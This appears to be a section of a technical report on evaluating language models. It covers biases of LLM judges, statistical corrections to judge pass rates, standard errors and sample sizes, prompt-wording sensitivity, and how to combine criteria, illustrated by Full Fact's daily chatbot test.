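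One likely explanation is that two summaries of the same article are often about equally good, so a small preference for one position decides the verdict. Some support for this comes from Lukassen and colleagues, who also tested models that return a probability for each verdict instead of text. In most of their tests, irrelevant changes to a prompt reversed 30% of the verdicts these models had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. The choice of judge matters too, since *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the problem is worst in small models and nearly disappears when models reason at length before answering.

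A judge can be very consistent and still favour answers in one position, a bias that repeating a prompt in the same order will never reveal. In Norman and colleagues' study, Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability of all the judges (0.992), but it chose the answer in one position in about 69% of its comparisons.

### Longer answers

Early judges tended to prefer longer answers even when the extra text added nothing. Norman and colleagues found almost no relationship between length and verdict on MT-Bench, with correlations of about 0.01 or less for all 21 judges. They tested only one set of instructions, so the result may not hold for other rubrics.

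Lukassen and colleagues tested the effect of padding by adding unnecessary text to one of two answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded the padding, but all five judges from 2026 penalised it. This is arguably an improvement, but their instructions were to ignore length, so they failed to follow them. Penalising padding also causes wrong verdicts when the padded answer is still the better one. An evaluator who padded only the worse answers would miss this bias.

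Some judges still reward length. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) mentions a medical study in which long answers received high scores even when the researchers had paired them with unrelated questions. A rubric such as HealthBench's can also favour long answers even when the judge does not.

### A preference for its own answers

A judge that gives its own answers high marks may be biased, or the answers may be good. Ansari and colleagues separate these explanations by comparing how different judges rank the same answer. Eight models from four companies each answered 620 questions that doctors had asked at work, then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model had written each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven did.

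All eight judges favoured their own answers, including some whose answers ranked among the weakest. The bias remained with or without a rubric, and naming the model behind each answer reduced it by only 0.09 positions. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was about half as large. An advantage of more than one position out of eight could easily change which model comes first in a close ranking.

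The cause is less clear. A model may recognise its own style, or it may apply the same standards when it writes and when it judges. In the second case, the judge would favour any answer that met those standards, whoever wrote it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites studies in which judges also favoured models from the same family or with similar behaviour.

Judges' bias toward their own work is so hard to measure that studies disagree about it. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compared the scores that ten judges gave their own and others' work. Kimi K2.6 scored its own 1.09 points higher and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored its own 0.90 points lower, but the apparent self-preference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other differences. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's scores with reliable outside judgments of the same answers. *Are LLM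 Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes comparing how often a judge favours its own wrong answer with how often it favours an equally bad answer by another model. If a judge approves its own mistake only because the question is hard, it would approve another model's mistake too.

### Tone and invented sources

None of these studies isolates a confident tone, but Lukassen and colleagues tested two related features. They used answers that GPT-4-Turbo had rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, and added invented citations to other answers. Neither feature affected the judges from 2026 less than those from 2024. On questions with a definite answer, the newer judges picked the better response 94% to 98% of the time before any changes, but only 77% to 84% of the time in the tests of tone and padding. Tone also swayed the models that return probabilities. When the better response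 had an emotional tone, a typical one picked it only 42% of the time, down from 99%.

The effect of tone may be smaller than these figures suggest. The two original responses were equally correct and differed mainly in clarity, and an emotional rewrite could have made the better one less clear. The rewrites came from an earlier benchmark, and Lukassen and colleagues did no human checks beyond those its makers had reported. An invented citation hurt the better answer, but this penalty may be reasonable, since noticing a fake source is a good reason to trust an answer less.

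The bias towards answers described as popular seems to have largely gone. Claiming that up to 90% of people preferred the worse answer had little effect on the judges from 2026.

### Mistakes the judge would make itself

A judge cannot reliably mark a calculation that it would get wrong. MT-Bench hides this weakness because it measures agreement with people's preferences. JudgeBench tests whether a judge can tell a correct answer from an incorrect one in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and the same judges are much further apart on it. These are some of the kappas that Norman and colleagues report:

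| Judge | MT-Bench (preference) | JudgeBench (correctness) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.28 |

Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench, which measures agreement with people's preferences, but 20th on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can identify the correct answer. An evaluator who checked it only against people's preferences might trust it to grade arithmetic. The researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning, so some judges may do better in normal use.

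Different judges often make the same mistakes. Lukassen and colleagues cite a study of rubric grading that examined the errors Jev, one of the models that return probabilities, was most confident about. On those errors, about 96% of the verdicts by other language models repeated Jev's wrong answer. In Lukassen and colleagues' own tests, irrelevant changes altered the verdicts of both kinds of judge on largely the same prompts. The models may share weaknesses, but some of the answer keys could also be wrong.

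### Testing the remedies

Giving an automatic judge the right answer, or a precise question to check, is the best-supported way to make up for gaps in its knowledge. In MultiChallenge, for example, judges agreed with people far more often when they had a specific yes-or-no question for each conversation. This method fails when the supplied answer or question is wrong, and someone has to write one for every prompt.

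**One criterion at a time.** Song and colleagues had their judge label one behaviour per prompt, which makes mistakes easier to trace, but they did not test whether this made the labels more accurate. Lukassen and colleagues compared request formats directly, using eight models that return probabilities. In one format, each model compared two answers on six qualities separately, and the researchers averaged the results. Bias fell in some models and rose in others, and the format changed a model's average by no more than 4.1 points.

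More concrete scoring criteria can help a capable judge. Huang and colleagues rewrote a rubric for emotional support so that judges had to count things instead of forming an impression. This reduced the spread of scores among strong judges by 85% but barely helped a small model, Qwen2.5-7B.

Evaluators can remove position bias by having the judge compare each pair in both orders and combining the results. Instructions to ignore the order do not remove it. Evaluators can treat a pair as a tie if the verdict changes, or average the two probabilities if the judge provides them. This doubles the number of judge calls, and the gain in accuracy can be small. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests of models that return probabilities, the gain ranged from −0.2 to 3.8 percentage points.

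**Panels of judges.** Running the same judge again does little to correct its biases. In Huang and colleagues' study, scores on a 10-point scale varied by about 0.1 points when the same judge repeated the task, but by about 1.4 points between judges. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of models from several companies, which would dilute each judge's bias toward its own answers. But a panel will not correct an error that all its models make, and the models' agreement can then be mistaken for evidence that the verdict is right.

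**Search and other tools.** A judge with web access can look up facts, and one that can run a program can check a calculation. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews judges that run such checks before reaching a verdict. The evidence in the earlier sections is mixed. Reading whole documents helped HalluHard's judge slightly at best, and Claude Opus 4.8 without search did better than most of the systems that searched. Tools help with facts and calculations but do little to correct a judge's bias against an answer's tone.

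### Correcting the pass rate

If people have labelled enough answers to measure a judge's errors, evaluators can correct the overall score without fixing the judge. Suppose a judge passes 80% of a model's answers. The labelled sample shows that it passes 95% of good answers and rejects 70% of bad ones, which means that it also passes 30% of the bad ones. If the true share of good answers is *g*, the judge's pass rate should be:

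0.95 × *g* + 0.30 × (1 − *g*) = 0.80

Solving for *g* gives the formula that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend, which dates back to a 1978 method for medical screening tests:

corrected rate = (pass rate + share of bad answers rejected − 1) ÷ (share of good answers passed + share of bad answers rejected − 1)

Here the formula gives (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.70 − 1), or 77%, so the judge's score was 3 points too high. For a very good model the score would be too low, because the judge would have few bad answers to pass by mistake and many good ones to reject. With this judge, that happens when the true rate is above about 86%.

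Raw scores also shrink the differences between models. A true gap of 10 points appears as only 6.5, because each extra percentage point of good answers raises this judge's pass rate by 0.65 points. This number, the denominator of the formula, is a useful measure of the judge's quality. It is 0 for a judge that passes good and bad answers equally often, and such a judge's verdicts provide no information about answer quality.

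Prediction-powered inference uses the same human labels differently. It starts with the judge's pass rate on all the answers and corrects it by the average difference between the judge and people on the labelled ones. Suppose the judge passes 80% of all the answers. In a random sample of 200, people pass 158 (79%) and the judge passes 164 (82%). The judge is 3 points too generous on the sample, so the estimate for the whole set is 3 points below 80%, or 77%. The human labels alone would have given 79%, because the sample contained slightly better answers than the rest.

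The table compares the methods, assuming the judge has also scored 1,000 other answers. The margins are approximate and cover the true value 95% of the time, except for the raw rate's margin, which does not account for the judge's errors.

| Method | Estimate | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw pass rate | 80% | ±2.5 points |
| Correction with the two error rates | 77% | ±7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 77% | ±5 points |
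| The 200 human labels alone | 79% | ±6 points |

In this example, the human labels alone give a more precise estimate than correcting the judge's scores with its error rates. Lee and colleagues found the same for seven current judges comparing chatbot answers, although the corrected judge was more precise on an easier benchmark. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) work out in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* when prediction-powered inference is more precise than this correction.

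Prediction-powered inference needs labelled answers that resemble the rest. Suppose the evaluators had instead collected 100 good and 100 bad answers. The judge would pass 125 of them and people 100, a difference of 12.5 points, and the estimate would drop to 67.5%. Correcting for the judge's error rates would still give 77%, because that method measures the two kinds of mistake separately.

A different weakness of that correction is that it often uses error rates measured on another model's answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with biology questions whose correct answers were known. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but it scored 12.7 points lower in the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened the false gap to 33.0 points. The judge was close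 to useless on Gemma's answers, where the correction's denominator was only 0.09, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's.

With separate labels for each model, prediction-powered inference put Gemma ahead by 14.9 points instead of 4.8. Fiedler advises evaluators to report the judge's error rates for each model and to weaken their claims when these rates are high or differ a lot between models. To rank ten models, evaluators would therefore need to label a sample from each.

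### Human graders and their limits

Each of these corrections treats the human labels as the truth, which is reasonable for many tasks. *EuroExec* (2026), which tests models on decisions that business executives face, concludes that human evaluation is the best way to assess open-ended work. A person with the right experience can notice that a plan would fail in practice, even if nobody included that risk in a rubric.

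The same study lists several limitations. Experts are expensive, and a different group would give different scores. A benchmark graded by people is also hard to extend, because the same experts are rarely available when the next model appears. New graders would have to rescore the old answers to show whether a change in scores came from the model or the graders.

People disagree most about subjective qualities. Huang and colleagues put the correlation between human ratings of emotional support at about 0.45, and cite research in which agreement stayed low even with 100 ratings per item. Some of the disagreement reflects the raters' backgrounds and cultures, so recruiting more people from the same group will not remove it. Huang and colleagues' automatic judges had a rank correlation of 0.40 with ratings from real support conversations, but only 0.15 on a measure that handles tied scores better.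 It is hard to tell whether such weak correlations mean that the judges are poor or that the ratings are too inconsistent for any judge to match.

Human graders also share some of the judges' biases. Lukassen and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which invented references and elaborate formatting swayed people as well as models. On technical questions, a grader without the relevant knowledge may have little besides these cues to judge by. A layperson can check whether an answer respects the paracetamol user's 3 g limit but may not know that ibuprofen belongs to a different drug class, so a panel of laypeople could agree on the wrong verdict.

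If evaluators keep the labelled answers, they can measure a new judge model's errors on them without any new human work. They still need fresh labels for each new model under test, because the judge may make different mistakes on that model's answers.

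## Sampling error, prompt wording and the combined result

A score would be uncertain even if the judge made no mistakes. The evaluators tested only some of the prompts they could have written, used one wording for each and usually collected only one answer. Other prompts, other wordings or a second run would have given a somewhat different score.

### The standard error

The standard error is the typical distance between a score measured on a sample of prompts and the score the model would get on all prompts of the same kind. When each answer is either right or wrong, the formula is:

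standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

Here *p* is the share of right answers and *n* is the number of prompts. For a model that gets 80% of 400 unrelated prompts right, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 400), or 2 percentage points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives the usual 95% confidence interval, here about 76% to 84%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts.

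*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out these methods for language models. Miller treats the prompts in a test as a random draw from an unlimited population of prompts. If scores can be fractions, as with F1, he replaces *p* × (1 − *p*) with the variance of the scores, a measure of their spread around the average. He notes that the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models used the formula for right-or-wrong scores on fractional scores too, which tends to make the intervals too wide.

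The formula accounts only for the luck of the draw. It does not detect bias from convenience sampling or adversarial selection.

### Variants of the same prompt

Suppose the 400 prompts are really 100 base prompts in four variants each. A model that fails one variant of the paracetamol prompt will probably fail the others, so the second, third and fourth variants add less information than new prompts would. If every base prompt has the same number of variants, the effective number of prompts is:

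effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (variants per base prompt − 1) × correlation)

The correlation is 0 if results on one variant give no information about the others, and 1 if all four variants always get the same result.

| Correlation between variants | Effective number of prompts | Standard error at 80% correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 2.0 points |
| 0.5 | 160 | 3.2 points |
| 1 | 100 | 4.0 points |

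Miller's formula also works for groups of different sizes. For each pair of prompts in the same group, it multiplies the two scores' deviations from the overall average, then adds up the products. When the groups are equal in size, a simpler method gives almost the same result: averaging the scores of the four variants of each base prompt and applying the ordinary formula to the 100 averages.

The correction can be large. DROP, a test of reading comprehension, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. For one of Anthropic's models, the standard error was 0.44 points when Miller ignored the grouping and 1.34 when he accounted for it, so the questions gave about as much information as 1,000 unrelated ones. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, the error nearly doubled. On a third test, with about three questions per passage, it rose by only 10%. The correlation within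 a group therefore has to be estimated from the data.

### More prompts or more answers

Part of the standard error comes from the choice of prompts and part from randomness in the model's answers. Averaging the scores of several answers to each prompt reduces only the second part.

In Miller's example, prompts range evenly from ones the model always gets wrong to ones it always gets right. Two answers per prompt cut the variance of the score by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of prompts would also cut it by half. For the same number of answers, 800 prompts answered once are therefore better than 400 answered twice. Evaluators who pay experts to write each prompt may still prefer the second option, but the 800 answers do not count as 800 prompts, because two answers to one prompt are as closely related as two variants of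 a prompt.

Miller advises against trying to reduce the variance more easily by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness in generation. For example, a model might answer true-or-false questions on which its chance of being right varies evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature 0 it always gives its more likely answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. The variance of the score is then the same as with one random answer per question, and repeating the questions no longer reduces it. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score. If the chance of being right instead varies evenly from one third to 1, the model scores 67% on average with normal randomness and 75% at temperature 0.

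### Comparing two models

Evaluators usually want to know which of two models is better. If both answered the same prompts, it is wasteful to compare their two confidence intervals. Suppose model A gets 330 of 400 prompts right (82.5%) and model B gets 310 (77.5%):

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 290 | 40 |
| A wrong | 20 | 50 |

If the evaluators treat the scores as separate experiments, the standard error of the difference is 2.8 points. The interval for A's lead then runs from −0.5 to 10.5 points, so the lead could be chance. But both models get the same score on 340 of the prompts, and these prompts don't show which model is better. Miller recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on every prompt and calculating the standard error of these differences. Here it is 1.9 points, and the interval runs from 1.2 to 8.8, so A is probably better. This method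 gives a smaller standard error when the same prompts are hard for both models, which is usually the case.

A similar calculation gives the number of prompts a test needs. Miller finds that it takes 969 prompts to detect a true difference of 3 points four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, so he recommends at least 1,000 for new tests. But the variance in his example should be 1/12 instead of 1/9, and with that correction his formulas give 727.

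The example also assumes that generation adds no randomness, which can be true when the evaluator can read the probability of each option in a multiple-choice question. With one randomly generated answer per prompt, the same formula requires about 3,600 prompts. Few suites of free-form prompts are that large, so many published gaps of 2 or 3 points are too small for the tests that produced them to detect reliably. With 198 prompts, collecting ten answers to each instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to about 7.

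### Small suites

These formulas rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent scores approximately follows a bell curve. With few prompts, this approximation may be poor, especially when the score is close to 0% or 100%. If a model gets all of 20 prompts right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty about its accuracy. If it gets 19 right, the interval extends from 85% to 105%.

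The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for right-or-wrong scores, cannot go above 100%. It gives 84% to 100% for 20 correct answers out of 20, and 76% to 99% for 19 out of 20. For 320 out of 400, it differs from the usual interval by only about 0.3 points at each end, so evaluators can use it for any number of prompts, as long as the prompts are unrelated. For grouped prompts, the number of groups matters more than the number of prompts, so a suite of 400 prompts made from 80 variants of each of five base prompts is still a small sample.

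Large suites have the same problem when evaluators divide them into smaller groups. If 400 prompts are split evenly across 20 situations, each situation has 20 prompts, and a score of 80% in one situation has a standard error of 9 points. The lowest score may be lowest by chance, so evaluators should test that situation again with new prompts before drawing conclusions.

Rare but serious faults need a separate rule. If a model gives no dangerous dose in *n* unrelated prompts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. After 100 safe answers, for example, the true rate could still be about one dangerous answer in 33.

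### The dispute over wording

When every prompt has its own wording, the standard error already includes the variation from wording. But many suites put the same instructions around every prompt, such as "Answer with a single letter". A template that happens to suit a model then raises its score on the whole suite, and adding prompts does not correct this. Suppose a change of template typically moves the score by 2 points. With 400 prompts and a sampling error of 2 points, the total error is 2.8 points. Using 4,000 prompts with the same template would reduce it to 2.1, and spreading the original 400 over five templates would reduce it almost as much, to about 2.2.

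Studies disagree about how much wording affects scores. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a 2023 study by Sclar and colleagues in which formatting details such as capital letters, spaces and separators changed LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 points. For GPT-3.5, the gap between the best and worst format reached 56 points on one task, but the median gap was 6.4 points. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Mizrahi and colleagues that covered 20 models, 39 tasks and 6.5 million test cases. In that study, paraphrasing the instructions changed both the models' scores and their ranking.

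Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspected that the scoring caused much of this. Some evaluators extract answers with a fixed pattern, while others compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the options without reading its answer. A change of template can make either method mark a model wrong even when it can answer the question correctly. The team ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each and compared the usual scoring with a judge model that assessed the meaning of the answers.

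On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the usual scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Using the judge also raised the average rank correlation between templates for four open models from 0.30 to 0.92. On the mathematics benchmark, the conventional program recognised equivalent expressions and was about as stable as the judge, so the problem is rigid matching, not programs in general.

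This is strong evidence that scoring can create large swings, but Hua and colleagues tested other models, so their results don't show how much of LLaMA-2-13B's 76 points came from scoring. Their human check also qualifies the conclusion. People marked the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates, and in 27% of cases the same model was right with some templates and wrong with others. That share was 12% on SimpleQA and 48% on a set of difficult science questions. An average can stay the same while individual answers change, because some become right as others become wrong.

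Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) measure these individual changes in *The Wording Effect*. They reworded each of 1,500 problems from three benchmarks about 20 times, for example by turning a calculation into a story or addressing it to a chef. A judge model scored the answers and accepted "12", "twelve" and "a dozen" as the same, so rigid matching cannot explain the results. Microsoft's Phi-4 got 93.4% of the school maths problems right in their original wording. It got only 38.2% right in every wording, and 99.2% right in at least one.

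Phi-4's 38.2% is less alarming than it looks, because a model with an independent 5% chance of failing each of 20 rewordings would get all 20 right on only 36% of problems. The figure falls as the researchers add rewordings, and it does not estimate how Phi-4 would score with another wording. The researchers' conclusion that the best models depend most on wording is also less alarming, because a model that starts at 93% can lose 93 points but gain only 7.

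Some of the rewordings may also have changed the problem. The most damaging kind, which splits a problem into a series of explicit questions, turned 48.9% of correct answers into wrong ones. In the printed example, the reworded problem concerns four books on a shelf but gives none of their thicknesses, at least in the shortened form shown, and Phi-4 replied that it had too little information. A language model checked that each rewording kept the original answer, and no human reviewed those checks. Extra white space, the least damaging change, turned 11.7% of correct answers into wrong ones.

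All eight models in that study are small, with at most 34 billion parameters. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, include two leading models of 2025. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost to the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks:

| Kind of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors, missing or merged words | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
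| Stray quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added material, such as a persona or an emotional phrase | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

Stray characters, which no user would expect to matter, badly affected the small Llama model but hardly affected the two stronger models. Noise in the words themselves lowered every model's score. Each figure is the worst result in its group, so a typical change lowers the score less. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. For Opus 4.5, step-by-step reasoning reduced the average loss from noisy words only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

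Romanou and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation between right and wrong answers came from models answering the same question correctly at some times and incorrectly at others. This accounted for over a quarter of the variation for the two commercial models and about half for most of the open ones. They ran each prompt once, so these shares include any random variation in generation and are upper limits on the effect of changing the prompt. Their finding that a single change altered the ranking in 63% of cases applies to six open models, and a swap between two adjacent models would count as a change.

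The studies conflict less than their titles suggest. If the scorer judges answers by their meaning, changing the prompt template usually moves a capable model's average score by a point or two. Wording much more often changes whether the model answers a particular question correctly. A buyer comparing two models that are 10 points apart can therefore mostly ignore wording, but it matters to a buyer who needs the model to give the correct drug dose every time. Evaluators should treat typing errors separately and include them in the test suite on purpose, instead of trying to average out their effect, because real users make them.

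A handful of templates is enough to estimate the average, but finding the prompts on which a model is unstable takes more. In Thakur and colleagues' data, one rewording exposed 30% of the unstable problems, five exposed 74% and ten exposed 93%.

Evaluators should also check whether a new wording changes every model's score by a similar amount. *AlienBench* (2026), which has models invent alien creatures, repeats its test with five paraphrases of the prompt. For each pair of wordings, it reports the average change in score and the rank correlation across models. If a paraphrase using "envision" lowers every model's score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but the scores are not comparable with those from the old wording. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends publishing the exact template, the generation settings, the number of variants and the rule for combining their results.

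### Combining the criteria

Once each criterion has a score and a margin of error, evaluators can average the four scores, take a weighted sum, count only the answers that meet all four criteria, or report the scores separately.

Suppose a model meets each criterion in 90% of its answers. The average score is 90%, but the share of answers that meet all four criteria could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. It is 90% if the same tenth of the answers fails all four criteria, and 60% if no answer fails more than one. If the failures are independent, it is 66% (0.9 to the power of 4). The four scores are identical in all of these cases, so no average or weighted sum of them can show which case applies.

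The share of answers that meet every criterion is the combined result closest to what a user with one question experiences. Like any single verdict, it doesn't show what is wrong with an answer, and the judge's mistakes accumulate across criteria. If the judge wrongly fails 5% of good answers on each of the four criteria, and these mistakes are independent, a flawless model will pass only 81% of the time.

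Adding up scores for different criteria, like adding up rubric points, lets a strength in one area make up for a weakness in another. Which?, the British consumer organisation, marked chatbots' answers to questions such as how equity release works. It scored them out of 100, with up to 20 points each for accuracy, honesty, relevance, clarity and ethical responsibility. An answer with 5 points for accuracy and full marks for everything else gets 85, the same as an answer with 17 on every criterion. Most people would want the second answer to a question about a pension. A compulsory minimum score for accuracy would prevent high marks on other criteria from making up for inaccuracy.

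The FACTS Score is a plain average of four test results. Cheng and colleagues publish it to make comparison easy, while noting that the separate results are more informative. These are four of the 15 models in their table from December 2025, in per cent, with the parts rounded:

| Model | FACTS Score | Grounding | Images | Memory | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 74 | 47 | 63 | 64 |
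| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 70 | 44 | 56 | 78 |
| o3 | 52.0 | 36 | 40 | 57 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.3 | 62 | 39 | 31 | 73 |

The average scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 differ by 0.3 points, which is well within the margin of error, but GPT-5 leads by 14 points on questions that need a search. o3 is 26 points better than Opus 4.5 at answering from memory and 26 points worse at staying within a supplied document, so the differences cancel out in the average. The average would therefore mislead a law firm choosing a model to summarise its own files.

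Equal weights also don't give the four tests equal influence on the ranking. The 15 models' scores range over 61 points on the memory test but only 24 on the search test, so a model's rank depends far more on its memory score than on its search score. Evaluators who want each criterion to count equally have to put the scores on a common scale, for example by dividing each test's scores by their standard deviation across the models, but every model's total then depends on which other models are in the table.

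However evaluators combine the four scores, they should calculate the combined score for each prompt before working out the standard error. The four scores come from the same answers and tend to rise and fall together, so a formula that treats them as independent will usually underestimate the standard error.

Separate scores avoid these choices but do not produce a ranking unless one model is best on every criterion. They also create more chances for a difference to appear by luck. Ten models form 45 pairs, so four criteria give 180 comparisons. If all ten models were equally good, about nine of these comparisons would look significant at the usual 5% level.

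### Full Fact's 22 questions

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a British test of chatbots published by Full Fact in October 2026, keeps its five criteria separate: factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and civic responsibility, which includes balance on democratic questions. Fact-checkers and data scientists put the same 22 questions to leading models every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. People marked the answers against prepared reference answers.

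Many of the answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehoods behind some of the more sensitive questions. The weaknesses differed by criterion. Models sometimes presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, several models gave one answer for the whole UK and left out the necessary caveats. Models did not always attribute claims to sources clearly. In a handful of cases the answers were plainly inconsistent, and one model stopped answering coherently.

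A single total would have hidden most of this, because an answer can fail on one criterion and do well on others. An answer that gives the English rule to somebody in Scotland may be accurate for England, and one that gives an outdated benefit rate may still have a good source and a balanced tone.

Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* (2026) reports that in an earlier trial, models made dozens of major errors when assessing false claims, and several gave misinformation about fake content circulating online even after Full Fact had published its fact-checks. That trial concentrated on false claims in circulation, so the better results in October are not evidence that the models had improved.

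The October study's main limit is its number of questions. Asking 22 questions on 70 days would produce 1,540 answers per model, but these would form 22 groups of closely related answers. If a model answered 80% of the questions correctly and never changed its answers, the standard error of its estimated accuracy on questions of this kind would be about 8.5 percentage points, however many weeks the test ran. The study is therefore better at showing that a type of failure occurs than at measuring how common it is.

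Britain's Open Data Institute (ODI) took the opposite approach, generating over 22,000 question-answer pairs from the British government's website and testing 11 models on them. It reported factuality, abstention and length separately. If the questions were unrelated, a score of 80% would have a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. But questions generated from the same page are related, so the real error is larger. Generated questions may also differ from the ones citizens ask.

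Asking the same questions every day can reveal answers that change, which a single run of 22,000 questions would miss, but it does not explain why they change. A chatbot that is wrong on Sunday and right on Monday may have received an update, found a better web page or generated a different answer by chance. Asking each question several times on the same day would show how much of the variation is due to chance.
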